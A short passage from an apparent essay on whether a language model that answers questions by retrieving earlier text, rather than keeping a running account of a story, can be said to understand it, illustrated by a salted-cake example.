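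Experiments can show whether a model relies on retrieval or keeps a running account, but they can't settle whether retrieval is enough for understanding. A student who answers every question about a novel by turning back to the right pages and combining what she finds there has understood something, though perhaps not in the sense that a psychologist of reading means. If the salt experiment favoured retrieval, two researchers could accept the results and still disagree about whether the model understood the story. One would say that the model follows the story, because it works out that the cake is salty whenever that matters. The other would object that while Mary was sweeping the floor, the model had no record of what was in the cake.
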